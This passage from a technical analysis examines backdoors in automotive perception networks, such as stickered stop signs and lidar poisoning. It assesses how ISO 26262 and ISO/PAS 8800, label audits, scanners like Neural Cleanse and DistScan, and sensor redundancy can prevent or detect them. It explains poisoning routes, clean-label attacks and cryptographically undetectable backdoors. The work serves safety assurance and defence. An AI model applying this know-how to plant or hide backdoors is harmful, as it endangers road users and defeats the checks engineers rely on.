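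A clean test of this size is also weak by ISO 26262's hardware standards. If a car passes ten stop signs per hour of driving, a miss probability of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to 100,000 FIT, compared with the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. The sticker alone, before anyone misuses it, accounts for 950 FIT, which is 95 times the limit, and the test would probably not reveal the backdoor. However, the hardware limit does not apply to the network, and something else in the car may still detect the sign.

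### Repeated frames

A car sees the same stop sign many times as it approaches, so it seems very unlikely to miss the sign completely. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, uses a stop-sign detector to show how ISO's guidance on AI in road vehicles works. Hawkins derives a requirement for the network from the permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, the number of detections the car needs and its braking distance. The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

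If each frame has a 5% chance of a miss and the frames are independent, the probability that ten frames in a row all miss is

0.05^10 ≈ 0.0000000000001, or about 1 in 10 trillion

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera that records ten frames per second has more than 50 chances to find the sign.

A trigger that is visible in every frame makes the misses dependent. The engineers then have to calculate the two cases separately:

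P(ten misses) = P(trigger) · P(ten misses, given the trigger) + P(no trigger) · P(ten misses, given no trigger)

If the sticker has the invented frequency of one in ten million and hides the sign for ten frames in a row in 60% of encounters with it, the first term is 6 in 100 million and the second is still about 1 in 10 trillion. When the detector misses ten frames in a row, the cause is then about 600,000 times as likely to be the sticker as chance.

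Ordinary misses can depend on each other too. *The missing link* (2021), which proposes a way to argue that a perception component is safe, considers why a network might misjudge the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by the way the car's paint reflects light will recur in every frame. Errors caused by a sticker would also recur, because the sticker stays on the sign during the whole approach.

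Hawkins's 95% requirement does not restrict how the 5% of misses are distributed. A detector can meet it by missing every sign in one frame out of 20, or by finding 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never finding the twentieth. The first pattern of misses would hardly affect the car's driving, but the second would make the car run a stop sign if nothing else intervened.

Experiments on driving behaviour confirm that the distribution of perception failures over time matters. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an automated car followed another vehicle while the researchers varied how often its perception failed. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025)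 describes one system approaching a stopped car. The system's tracker, which remembers objects between frames, loses the car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A limit on consecutive misses is therefore a better safety requirement than a limit on the share of frames missed. Testing against it would also expose a backdoor more clearly, but only if the test contained the trigger.

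### Trigger frequency and attack success rate

The probability that a car misses a sign because of the backdoor is a product of two factors:

P(miss from the backdoor) = trigger frequency × attack success rate

The trigger frequency is the share of encounters in which the trigger is present. Engineers need further factors to estimate the risk of injury from a miss. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* multiplies the rate of a dangerous scenario by the probabilities of wrong behaviour, of a collision and of an injury. In one of its examples, a car encounters a partly blocked lane once every 50 hours and must not fail to react in more than 5 of 10 million cases. Proving that directly would take about two million trials without a failure.

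Engineers who know the trigger can measure the attack success rate, which was 60% to 85% in physical tests of one attack on traffic signs. The rate depends on the weights, the trigger's appearance and the viewing conditions. The trigger frequency depends on what is on the road, and engineers can estimate it well for some accidental backdoors. *The missing link* suggests using weather services for the frequency of rain and vehicle sales statistics for the frequency of car colours. Weather records would also help with a backdoor triggered by umbrellas. If the trigger is the sticker on signs awaiting removal, the road authority may know how many it has put up.

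Suppose 2% of the pedestrians a car encounters are under umbrellas, and a backdoor makes the network miss 95% of them. That is 1.9% of all pedestrians. A correctly labeled test of 1,000 pedestrians that reflects the operating distribution would include about 19 additional misses. The engineers would probably notice that all of them involve umbrellas, and would then correct the training labels and retrain the network. The backdoors whose rates are easiest to estimate are therefore mostly those that engineers would find and remove.

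ISO 21448 already includes a factor of this kind for natural conditions such as rain or glare. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the standard lists "occurrence", the probability of encountering a triggering condition during operation, as a contribution to risk but never formally defines it. They propose using that description as the definition.

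An attacker can set the trigger frequency. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes backdoors in networks that make driving decisions, triggered by a manoeuvre of nearby cars, such as two vehicles passing at the same time. The three manoeuvres it tested were chosen to be rare, so that the backdoor would seldom activate by accident, and had frequencies of 0.065% to 0.130% in a public dataset of recorded traffic. An attacker with two cars could stage the manoeuvre at any time, and the trigger frequency for the victim would then be 100%.

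The frequency of an accidental trigger can change in the same way. An estimate based on the road authority's stickers holds only until somebody discovers that the sticker triggers the backdoor and starts using it deliberately.

Past frequencies are a poor guide to what an attacker will do, so security engineers usually grade attacks instead of giving them a rate. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) follows the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 and grades one threat, a shift in the input data that makes a network miss objects, as "Medium" because such inputs are rare. Such a grade can help a company decide which threats to deal with first, but engineers cannot multiply it by an attack success rate to get failures per hour.

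### Whether ISO 26262 is right to give no rate

Backdoors do not support the traditional argument that systematic faults have no probability because they are deterministic. If a trigger is known and appears at a stable frequency, the failure rate can be calculated by simple multiplication. Engineers in other industries already assign probabilities to systematic errors. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) estimate the remaining probability of a "systematic classification error" in networks that look for obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. With several redundant channels, they calculate a hazard rate below one in ten million per hour for trains running at up to 120 km/h.

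Backdoors do strengthen the other argument for ISO's approach, that nobody can estimate a rate for undiscovered faults. Unlike a programmer who confuses two units of speed, an attacker can choose a fault that the tests will miss, by designing a new sticker as the trigger. The sticker does not appear on ordinary roads, so even 30 million recorded encounters would not contain it. More testing of the same kind reduces the uncertainty about ordinary misses but gives no information about misses the sticker would cause.

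A single rate in the safety file, averaged over all roads, would also hide how the failures are distributed. Random hardware failures strike individual cars at different times and places, while a sticker at one junction affects every car with the backdoored network that passes it on the same day.

Perception networks still need numerical estimates of failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* observes that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify, which is impossible for perception because some misses always remain. BMW's framework therefore uses ISO 26262's methods for software faults, without a rate, and estimates probabilities for the limits of perception performance. Both methods could miss a planted backdoor. BMW's engineers would not assign it a probability if they treated it as a software fault, and if they treated it as a performance limit,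 they would estimate its probability from scenarios and test data that do not contain the trigger.

The Fraunhofer researchers recommend two separate arguments for each component: that its failure probability meets a target, and that its developers have avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable. This suits backdoors better than either argument alone. The failure probability is valid for ordinary roads, as long as the engineers state which distribution it applies to, but it is useless for planted triggers, so the second argument has to address those.

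Engineers can also estimate a miss probability that does not depend on how often stickers occur on the road, by putting stickers on the test signs. Suppose they test 3,000 signs, each with a randomly chosen sticker, and the detector finds them all. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that its average miss probability for such signs is below 1 in 1,000. But this is an average over stickers, and a backdoor may respond to only one of them. If the trigger is one design among 10,000 equally likely ones, the chance that the test includes it is about 26%.

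## Whether development processes can prevent or find a backdoor

Under ISO 26262, the evidence against systematic faults is a record of how engineers specified, built, reviewed and tested the product. Most of the methods they use check whether a program matches its specification. A network with a backdoor departs from its specification only when the trigger is present, and engineers cannot find the backdoor by reading the network's weights. Development processes can still keep out some backdoors, especially those that come from wrong labels or swapped files, but they are much less effective at showing that a finished network has none.

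### What the ISO 26262 software methods can reveal

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki went through the standard's software volume requirement by requirement, using the 2011 edition, and asked what still works for machine learning. They found two obstacles: engineers cannot fully specify a task such as recognising pedestrians, and people cannot interpret a neural network's weights. To measure the effect of each obstacle, they calculated the share of methods that remain usable at a given ASIL:

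S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here R(m, a) is 2 if ISO highly recommends method m at ASIL a and 1 if ISO recommends it. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. The averages over the four ASILs are:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
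| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

The 97% figure measures whether engineers can carry out a test, not whether the test would find anything. For example, engineers can test the backdoored detector on 1,000 ordinary stop signs, and it passes.

Requirements tracing links each safety requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it. For a trained network, the links must also include the data. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose two kinds of requirement, a partial specification of the network's behaviour and a specification of the data set. In the accidental version of the stop-sign example, a reviewer could start from the requirement to report every stop sign in force, follow it to the labelling rules, and find the contractor's instruction to leave stickered signs unboxed. This works only if the contractor wrote the instruction down and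 handed it over, and an attacker leaves no such document.

A partial specification can include invariants, which are changes to the input that must not change the output:

F(g(x)) = F(x) for every input x

In Salay and Czarnecki's example of an invariant, a pedestrian who moves to another part of the image must still be classified as a pedestrian. Engineers could write a similar invariant requiring that a stop sign with a small sticker on it still be classified as a stop sign. A backdoor triggered by such a sticker violates this rule, and writing the rule down gives testers a reason to try stickers. But the rule covers every possible small sticker, and testers can try only some of them.

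A design review covers the type of network, the data plan and the training procedure. It could expose the extra penalty that Dunnett and colleagues added to the loss to make the network miss signs, provided the supplier shows reviewers the loss it actually used. Checking the architecture would not reveal a backdoor, since the one in *BadNets* used exactly the layers the customer had specified.

Code inspection works on the programs that load the images, train the network and run it in the car, but not on the weights. Salay and Czarnecki note that if people could interpret a pedestrian classifier, a reviewer could find bad logic in it even without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like. Making neural networks interpretable in this way remains a research goal.

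Structural coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one photograph can run every statement in the program. Researchers have proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's units that at least one test image activates. If the backdoor depends on a unit that reacts only to the sticker, that unit stays inactive throughout testing, and engineers may investigate why. If it depends on a combination of units that ordinary images activate separately, the tests can reach full coverage without including the trigger. Testing every combination is impractical, because even a hundred units that are each on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations.

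In requirements-based testing, engineers divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the software should treat alike, and test a few members of each. They also test boundary values and use experience to guess where errors might be. An experienced tester might well choose "stop signs with stickers" as a class. Testers usually assume that a few stickers represent the rest, which is false for a detector that reacts to one sticker in 10,000.

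Salay and Czarnecki also recommend that engineers check why a test passed. This could reveal that a network identifies bears by the snow in the test pictures, but not that it reacts to something no test picture contains. ISO 26262 calls for unit testing to give confidence that the software has no unintended functionality. "Unintended functionality" fairly describes a backdoor, but the standard's methods for gaining this confidence start from requirements and program structure.

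### Whether weights are software or calibration data

In ISO 26262, "calibration data" means parameter values that engineers apply after building the software, such as an engine's idle speed. Calibration data must not contain executable code. A file of network weights fits this description quite well, because a separate program reads the numbers and does the arithmetic.

Reviewers cannot check a network's weights the way they check ordinary calibration values. An engineer can specify that the idle speed must lie between 600 and 1,000 revolutions per minute, and a reviewer can see that 8,000 is wrong. But a single weight of 0.5 has no meaning that anyone could use to check it against a permitted range. ISO 26262 also calls for protection against unintended changes to calibration data, for example through redundant storage or error-detecting codes. These measures protect the weights from a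 flipped bit, but they also preserve any backdoor already in them.

If the weights count as software, engineers have to decide what counts as a "unit" to specify and test. It could be the whole network, one layer or one neuron. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has an annex on identifying software units in systems based on neural networks, and another on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning.

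A perception network's weights are better treated as software than as calibration data, because they determine what the car recognises. The program that multiplies them could run a network for a different task. If the weights were treated as calibration data, most of the safety evidence would concern that small, well-tested program. But the choice affects how much evidence the manufacturer collects more than whether that evidence would expose a backdoor, because neither set of rules includes a method for interpreting the weights.

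### Tools, bought-in networks and proven in use

ISO 26262 has separate rules for things a manufacturer uses but did not develop for the project, including software tools. Engineers rate each tool on whether its malfunction could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely other checks are to catch that error. Software that trains a network can introduce errors into the weights, and later checks are unlikely to catch a backdoor, so the software would fall into the strictest of three levels. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 then highly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard.

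These rules help if somebody has tampered with the training program, or if a fault in the labelling software makes it skip stickered signs. In the stop-sign example, however, the training program works as intended and fits the network to the 200 wrong labels it is given.

A manufacturer that reuses existing software without changing it can qualify it as a component. The evidence includes the component's requirements, its known anomalies and tests against those requirements. A camera supplier could provide all of this without knowing about the backdoor. Pretrained weights fit the procedure badly, because the developer later changes them and whoever produced them may have had no requirements about road signs.

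The "proven in use" argument relies on a product's record in the field. For ASIL D, ISO requires the rate of observable incidents to be below one per billion hours, with 70% confidence. An observable incident is a failure that somebody reports to the manufacturer and that could violate a safety goal. If there are none, the required time in service is

T = −ln(0.3) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 billion hours

A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year get there in four years.

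Suppose all of them have the stop-sign backdoor. If each car passes ten stop signs per hour and one sign in ten million has the sticker, as in the earlier invented test, the fleet encounters the sticker about 1,200 times in those four years and misses about 1,140 of the signs. The record shows no detector failures unless somebody reports these misses and traces them to the detector. A driver who brakes in time, or whose car crosses an empty junction, has little reason to report the miss.

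If an attacker has designed a new sticker and not yet used it, the fleet encounters it zero times. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a clean record on the odds that the network has a backdoor:

odds after the record = odds before × P(clean record, given the backdoor) / P(clean record, given no backdoor)

When the trigger never appears, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1, so four years of faultless service do not change the odds.

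### The data measures in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. The document adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI in road vehicles. ISO concedes in the introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, given the variety of uses and the pace of change. Each project therefore has to use the document's principles to argue that its own risk is acceptably low.

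The largest addition compared with ISO 26262 is a separate life cycle for datasets, with safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. According to Hawkins, developers must identify possible insufficiencies in the dataset, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement, then specify countermeasures. They must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement.

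Hawkins's worked example shows what this involves for a detector of British road signs. The data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Staff remove signs that do not exist in Britain and generate artificial rain, fog and glare where real examples are scarce. One requirement is that the box must contain the entire sign, whatever obscures part of it, and annotators receive training on partly hidden signs. This requirement contradicts the contractor's instruction in the stop-sign example, so an inspector who applied it would mark every missing box as an error.

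Inspectors check the boxes by random sampling. If 200 of the 52,000 images lacked a box and the inspectors drew 500, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − 200/52,000)^500 ≈ 85%

On average, the inspectors would find about two signs with errors, a rate of 0.4%, which many projects would accept. They would discover the backdoor's cause only if they noticed that both signs had the same sticker and looked for others like them.

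The robustness requirement in the example covers four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data should include every viable combination of these, out of 1,728 in total. A sticker counts as slight obscuration at most, so data that covers every viable combination may still not contain the trigger.

Two other choices in the example matter for backdoors. Hawkins has people who took no part in development supply the verification images, because they are less likely to share a labelling contractor's misunderstanding of the task. Training starts from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, on the grounds that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. None of the example's five data requirements applies to the images that network was trained on, so the work on the dataset would not guard against a backdoor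 already in those weights.

Dataset maintenance becomes important once a car is on sale, because developers keep adding pictures and each batch may bring in a new labelling rule or contributor. If they keep every version of the dataset, they can work out which networks a bad batch has affected and retrain without it. ISO/PAS 8800 also has a chapter on confidence in training frameworks and other development tools, which extends the tool rules of ISO 26262 to the software that trains networks.

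### Label audits, provenance records and failure analysis

A label audit can be more selective than random sampling. Abbasi and colleagues describe methods that estimate which labels are probably wrong, or which training examples most influenced a given output, and send those to a person for review. Other methods compare each example with its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. A stickered stop sign without a box should stand out because it is close to thousands of signs that have one. These methods work best when the labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the pictures but leaves the labels correct, so a reviewer who compares the two finds no mismatch.

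Provenance records show who produced a file, from which data and with which program. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed the file since its producer signed it. Abbasi and colleagues point out that a signature does not detect a backdoor that the authorised producer put there. If engineers later discover the sticker problem, they can use the provenance records to find every picture the same contractor labelled.

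In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an established manufacturing method, to machine learning. In an FMEA, a team lists what could go wrong at each step of a process and rates each possible failure for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. The article divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and suggests controls for each, such as access logs, anomaly checks and independent validation data.

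Several of these controls would make poisoning harder, but the failures listed for the eleven steps do not include it. The list includes a security breach during data transfer, but as a threat to sensitive information. A team could add poisoning, but the scoring would tend to rank it low. On scales from 1 to 10, a planted backdoor might be rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 10 for detection, which gives a product of 100. Ordinary labelling mistakes rated 6, 6 and 4 would score 144. The occurrence rating of 1 would be a guess, because there is no record of past attacks on driving datasets to base it on.

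The table matches each route into the network with the measure most likely to stop it.

| Route | Most useful measure | How the backdoor could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's mistaken labelling rule | Tracing of labelling rules; audit by a separate team | The auditors follow the same rule |
| Altered pictures with wrong labels in a public dataset | Label audit; comparison with similar examples | Too few bad pictures to stand out |
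| Altered pictures with correct labels | Analysis of the network's internal representations | The pictures resemble clean ones there too |
| Pretrained weights with a backdoor | Training from scratch, or a scan of the weights | The developer audits only its own data |
| A dishonest supplier that controls training | Inspection of training code and records | The supplier shows different code |
| A weights file altered after training | Digital signature | The alteration happened before signing |

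### Looking for a trigger in a finished network

A carmaker that buys a finished camera system usually gets neither the training data nor the training code, but it can still examine the network. Reese and colleagues report that two approaches to detecting backdoors emerged from the TrojAI programme. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical anomalies without running the network. It is fast and works best on small networks when clean networks are available for comparison. Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the network to a pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly as networks grew.

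The best-known reconstruction method is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. For every class t that a network can report, it searches for the smallest patch that turns any image into t:

minimise Σ L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), t) + λ · |m|

The pattern p holds the patch's colours, and the mask m determines which pixels it covers. The first term falls as more images change to class t, and the second term, weighted by λ, penalises large masks. In a normal network, every class needs a fairly large patch. A backdoor is a shortcut to one class, so its patch is unusually small. Suppose a sign classifier has 43 classes, the median mask covers 60 pixels, and the typical (median) deviation from it is 10. A class that needs only 9 pixels gets an anomaly score of

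(60 − 9) / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 3.4

The constant 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations, and anything above 2 counts as suspicious.

The method assumes a small trigger that works on every image. Abbasi and colleagues report that it can fail when triggers are large, spread over the image or different for each input. For example, it would probably not flag an open umbrella as anomalously small, because the umbrella is as big as the person beneath it. Object detectors are harder to search because the searcher has to consider many boxes per image, and an attack that makes signs disappear has no target class. The method may also find a small patch that reveals a weakness nobody planted. This still matters to a safety engineer, because a sticker could exploit the weakness in the same way.

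If the training data are available, engineers can look for spectral signatures. They run all training examples with the same label through the network and record the activations of an inner layer, a list of numbers r(x) for each example. They then find the direction v along which these lists vary most, and score each example by its distance from the average r̄ in that direction:

score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

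Poisoned examples often share a strong internal signal, the trigger, and get the highest scores. The engineers remove those examples and retrain. In the stop-sign example, the stickered signs have no label, so they are not in the "stop sign" group. The engineers would instead have to search the regions that the detector treats as background.

A scanner's false-alarm rate can depend on the training recipe of the clean networks used to test it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows this for language models. Its weight-based method found every backdoor in the study. But when the researchers trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, two of six scored about 5% above the alarm threshold. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught the backdoored models.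 The researchers had measured the earlier false-alarm rate only on models that shared one training recipe. A carmaker that scans networks from several suppliers has the same problem, because it often does not know their recipes.

### Scanners for object detectors

Methods for finding backdoors in whole-image classifiers often work poorly on object detectors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a scanner for detectors. A detector first produces many candidate boxes, then non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. DistScan runs the detector on clean images, counts the candidates in each class before NMS, and compares each class's share with its share of the training labels. The researchers had observed that backdoor training shifts the candidates' class shares even when no trigger is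 present, so the scanner reports a backdoor if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The team tested 288 detectors of two common types, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, trained on two public collections of photographs. DistScan classified 96.99% of them correctly on average, 27 percentage points more than the best applicable older method. The attacks were "scene-level", meaning that one trigger disrupts the detection of everything in the picture. An older scanner, ODSCAN, fails against such attacks because it searches for a local trigger that turns one class into another. Another older scanner, MIA, compares two parts of a detector, but a scene-level attack corrupts both at once. MIA also applies only to two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN.

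The 97% figure is a best case. For every method, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same detectors they were testing, though they also tried setting it from clean detectors alone. They kept only backdoored detectors with an mAP above 60 on clean images and below 5 on images with the trigger. The stop-sign backdoor affects one class, and only when one sticker is present, so it would shift the overall shares much less. In the accidental version, the comparison is also unreliable because the reference shares come from the labels that lack the boxes.

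Accuracy also combines missed backdoors with false alarms, which matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner correctly classifies 97% of clean networks and 97% of backdoored ones, and one supplied network in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 1,000 networks, it would flag about 30 clean ones and probably the one with the backdoor. Only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look, but not rejecting a supplier's product.

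New attacks can also defeat a scanner that did well against older ones. Reese and colleagues found that methods for one kind of AI often failed on another, and that adapting them took considerable work. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing every defence against attackers who know how it works, and note that many published evaluations do too little of this testing. A passed scan is therefore evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner's developers tested, at the trigger sizes they tried.

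### Removing a backdoor

Engineers who know or suspect that a network has a backdoor can try to repair it by pruning units that stay inactive on clean images, since some of them may serve only the trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores any lost accuracy. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into units that the normal task also needs, so that pruning them damages both the backdoor and the network's normal performance.

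Fine-tuning alone does not reliably remove backdoors. In traffic-sign experiments, Dunnett and colleagues repeated each setting ten times with different clean images, and many attacks still worked after fine-tuning. A variant that favours solutions in which small changes to the weights matter little was also unreliable. They did not test pruning. They knew of no removal method designed for object detectors in general, and the one method made specifically for detectors works only on two-stage networks.

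Training a new network on corrected data is more dependable than fine-tuning, but it costs far more and requires that engineers have found the bad data. A carmaker that buys its camera system from a supplier may have to ask the supplier to retrain the network from scratch because of a suspicion that neither company can confirm.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Better scanners might seem to be a matter of time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that there is a limit, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. The setting resembles that of *BadNets*, with a customer who has a classifier trained by a dishonest company. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D gives practically the same result for an honest classifier f and the backdoored version f*:

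|P(D(f) = 1) − P(D(f*) = 1)| ≤ ε

Here ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the secret key's length. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in that length.

One theorem shows that a dishonest company can put a backdoor in any classifier, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist. The company adds a component that checks whether fine details of the input contain a valid signature, and changes the answer if they do. A customer who can run the classifier but not look inside it cannot find any input on which the original and backdoored versions differ, because that would amount to forging a signature. Somebody who sees inputs that activate the backdoor still cannot make new ones. A customer who opens the file could still find the component that checks signatures.

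Other theorems cover customers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for simple types of network. One type uses random Fourier features, where the hidden layer is random and training sets only the output layer. The company follows the training procedure except that it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret direction. Detecting this is as hard as the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, a relative of problems used in cryptography. A similar theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. It assumes that sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few of many variables, is hard.

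None of this proves that the stop-sign backdoor is undetectable. The theorems about visible weights do not cover modern detectors, which have many trained layers. The trigger in the proofs is a slight change to the input that the attacker calculates with a secret key. A sticker seen through rain by a moving camera would reproduce such a change poorly. The attacker must also control the training, and a contractor who only supplies labels does not. However, the signature theorem shows that if secure signatures exist, no efficient test that only runs a classifier can guarantee for every classifier that it has no backdoor.

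*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier result for visible weights to deep networks, if the supplier has first scrambled the network with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. The extension needs stronger assumptions, and a carmaker could refuse to accept a scrambled network.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function g with g(0) = 0. Then for any random r,

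g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r)

The user picks a random r, gives the network x + r and r in place of the input x, which may contain a trigger, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Both inputs look random, so the trigger has no effect, and repeating this with many values of r averages out ordinary errors. The paper proves versions of this for functions close to linear or polynomial ones, and for another class with a simple mathematical structure. The guarantee depends on the task, not on the supplier's honesty, which would suit a carmaker, but nobody has shown that recognising a stop sign in a photograph is a task of this kind.

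## Whether the rest of the vehicle can contain a backdoor

Development processes cannot show that a perception network has no backdoor, so the rest of the car may have to compensate for a network that misses certain stop signs. Under ISO 26262, manufacturers are expected to avoid systematic faults and to control those that remain after development. The car can control a backdoor only if it has another source of information that is unaffected by whatever caused the backdoor.

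### Dependent failures

ISO calls two failures dependent when they are not statistically independent:

P(A and B) ≠ P(A) · P(B)

Suppose two networks each miss one stop sign in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same sign about once in a million signs. But if one sign in 10,000 has a sticker that hides it from both networks, both miss at least one sign in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Testing each network separately would not reveal this, because each still misses only one sign in 1,000.

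A cascading failure occurs when one element's failure makes another fail, while a common cause failure occurs when a single event or root cause makes both fail. One of ISO's examples of a common cause is water entering a compartment that contains two control units. ISO calls the shared compartment a coupling factor. For two perception networks, the coupling factor could be a dataset, a labelling contractor or a set of pretrained weights. ISO adds that dependent failures can include software failures even if nobody calculates their probability, so engineers can look for common causes of a backdoor without giving it a failure rate.

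A common mode failure is a common cause failure in which the elements fail in the same manner. ISO describes a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the comparison does not detect the fault. Comparing the outputs of two networks likewise does not reveal a stop sign that both miss.

### ASIL decomposition

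ASIL decomposition lets engineers assign redundant safety requirements to sufficiently independent elements and lower the ASIL of each. For example, they can split an ASIL D requirement to detect stop signs into two ASIL B requirements, one for a camera network and one for a second channel. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement on its own.

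Decomposition does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures, so its main benefit is to let the carmaker develop each channel less strictly against systematic faults. The carmaker relies on the channels being independent to justify this, so a shared backdoor that makes both fail together is especially harmful.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that performs decomposition at runtime by checking that redundant subsystems are independent and diverse, then setting up suitable monitoring and voting. For perception networks, this check would need to include the origin of the training data, because two networks from different suppliers can look diverse even if both suppliers used the same public dataset.

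### Two copies, or two networks with the same data

Two copies of one network give the same output for the same image, so the second copy offers no protection against a backdoor. In a lockstep design, two processors run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle. The comparison can detect a damaged memory cell in one processor, but not a backdoor, because both processors run the network as written and produce the same wrong output. Giving each copy its own camera changes the viewing angle slightly, but both cameras can usually see the sticker that triggers the backdoor.

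Networks with different designs can also learn the same backdoor. In the 2025 lidar study, Chaturvedi and colleagues trained three networks, VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars, on the same poisoned recordings. VoxelNet divides space into a three-dimensional grid, while PointPillars projects the lidar points into a flat image. The attack shrank vehicle boxes by 94% on VoxelNet and SECOND and by 90% on PointPillars. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that four attacks worked on both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, two quite different camera detectors.

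Using networks of different designs sometimes helps. In the traffic-sign experiments by Dunnett and colleagues, attacks that change only the training data worked well on some types of network and hardly at all on others. A second network of a different type might therefore not have the backdoor, but engineers who do not know the trigger cannot test for it.

Shared pretrained weights are another possible common cause, since a backdoor in them can survive fine-tuning in both networks.

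ISO warns that diversity "does not guarantee independence", although it can deal with some common cause failures. To protect against backdoors, the second network would need its own pictures, labelling contractor, labelling rules and starting weights. This costs far more than training a second architecture on the existing data.

### Lidar and sensor fusion

A second type of sensor can help if it cannot detect the trigger. Lidar measures shape and reflectivity, and a thin printed sticker may make little difference to either. If the labelling contractor leaves stickered signs unboxed in both the camera and lidar recordings, the lidar network cannot distinguish those signs from others, so the missing boxes act like random labelling errors and slightly lower its confidence for all signs. An umbrella, however, changes the shape lidar measures, so an instruction to skip people under umbrellas could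 create the same backdoor in both networks.

Fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can take place inside one network or after separate networks have each produced a list of objects. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested MVX-Net, which fuses data inside one network. They poisoned the lidar half of its training data and left the camera images unaltered.

| Result with the real sign on a vehicle | VoxelNet, lidar only | MVX-Net, lidar and camera |
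|---|---|---|
| Reduction in box size, 15% of training data poisoned | 94% | 96% |
| Reduction in box size, 10% poisoned | 90% | 69% |
| Reduction in box size, 5% poisoned | 70% | 65% |
| Boxes that vanished in the disappearance attack | 95% | 58% |

Adding the camera weakened the box-shrinking attack at lower poisoning rates but did not stop it. The camera did more against the disappearance attack, but the fusion network's mAP on recordings with the trigger still fell by 99.77%, so the remaining boxes were probably of little use.

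*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that fusion can block ordinary camera triggers. The study altered only the camera images. The fusion networks project lidar points onto the image and mainly use the camera features at those points. Because the points are sparse, the networks ignore most of a small trigger, and the pixels they do use vary from one recording to the next. On the Focals Conv-F network, three existing attacks reduced box sizes by only 5% to 8%.

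The same attacks worked better on other networks. On EPNet, which uses image features more continuously, two of the three reduced box sizes by 92% and 95%. On MVX-Net the reductions were 39% to 49%, but the attacks also lowered the network's mAP on clean data from 94 to between 19 and 65, which a customer would notice.

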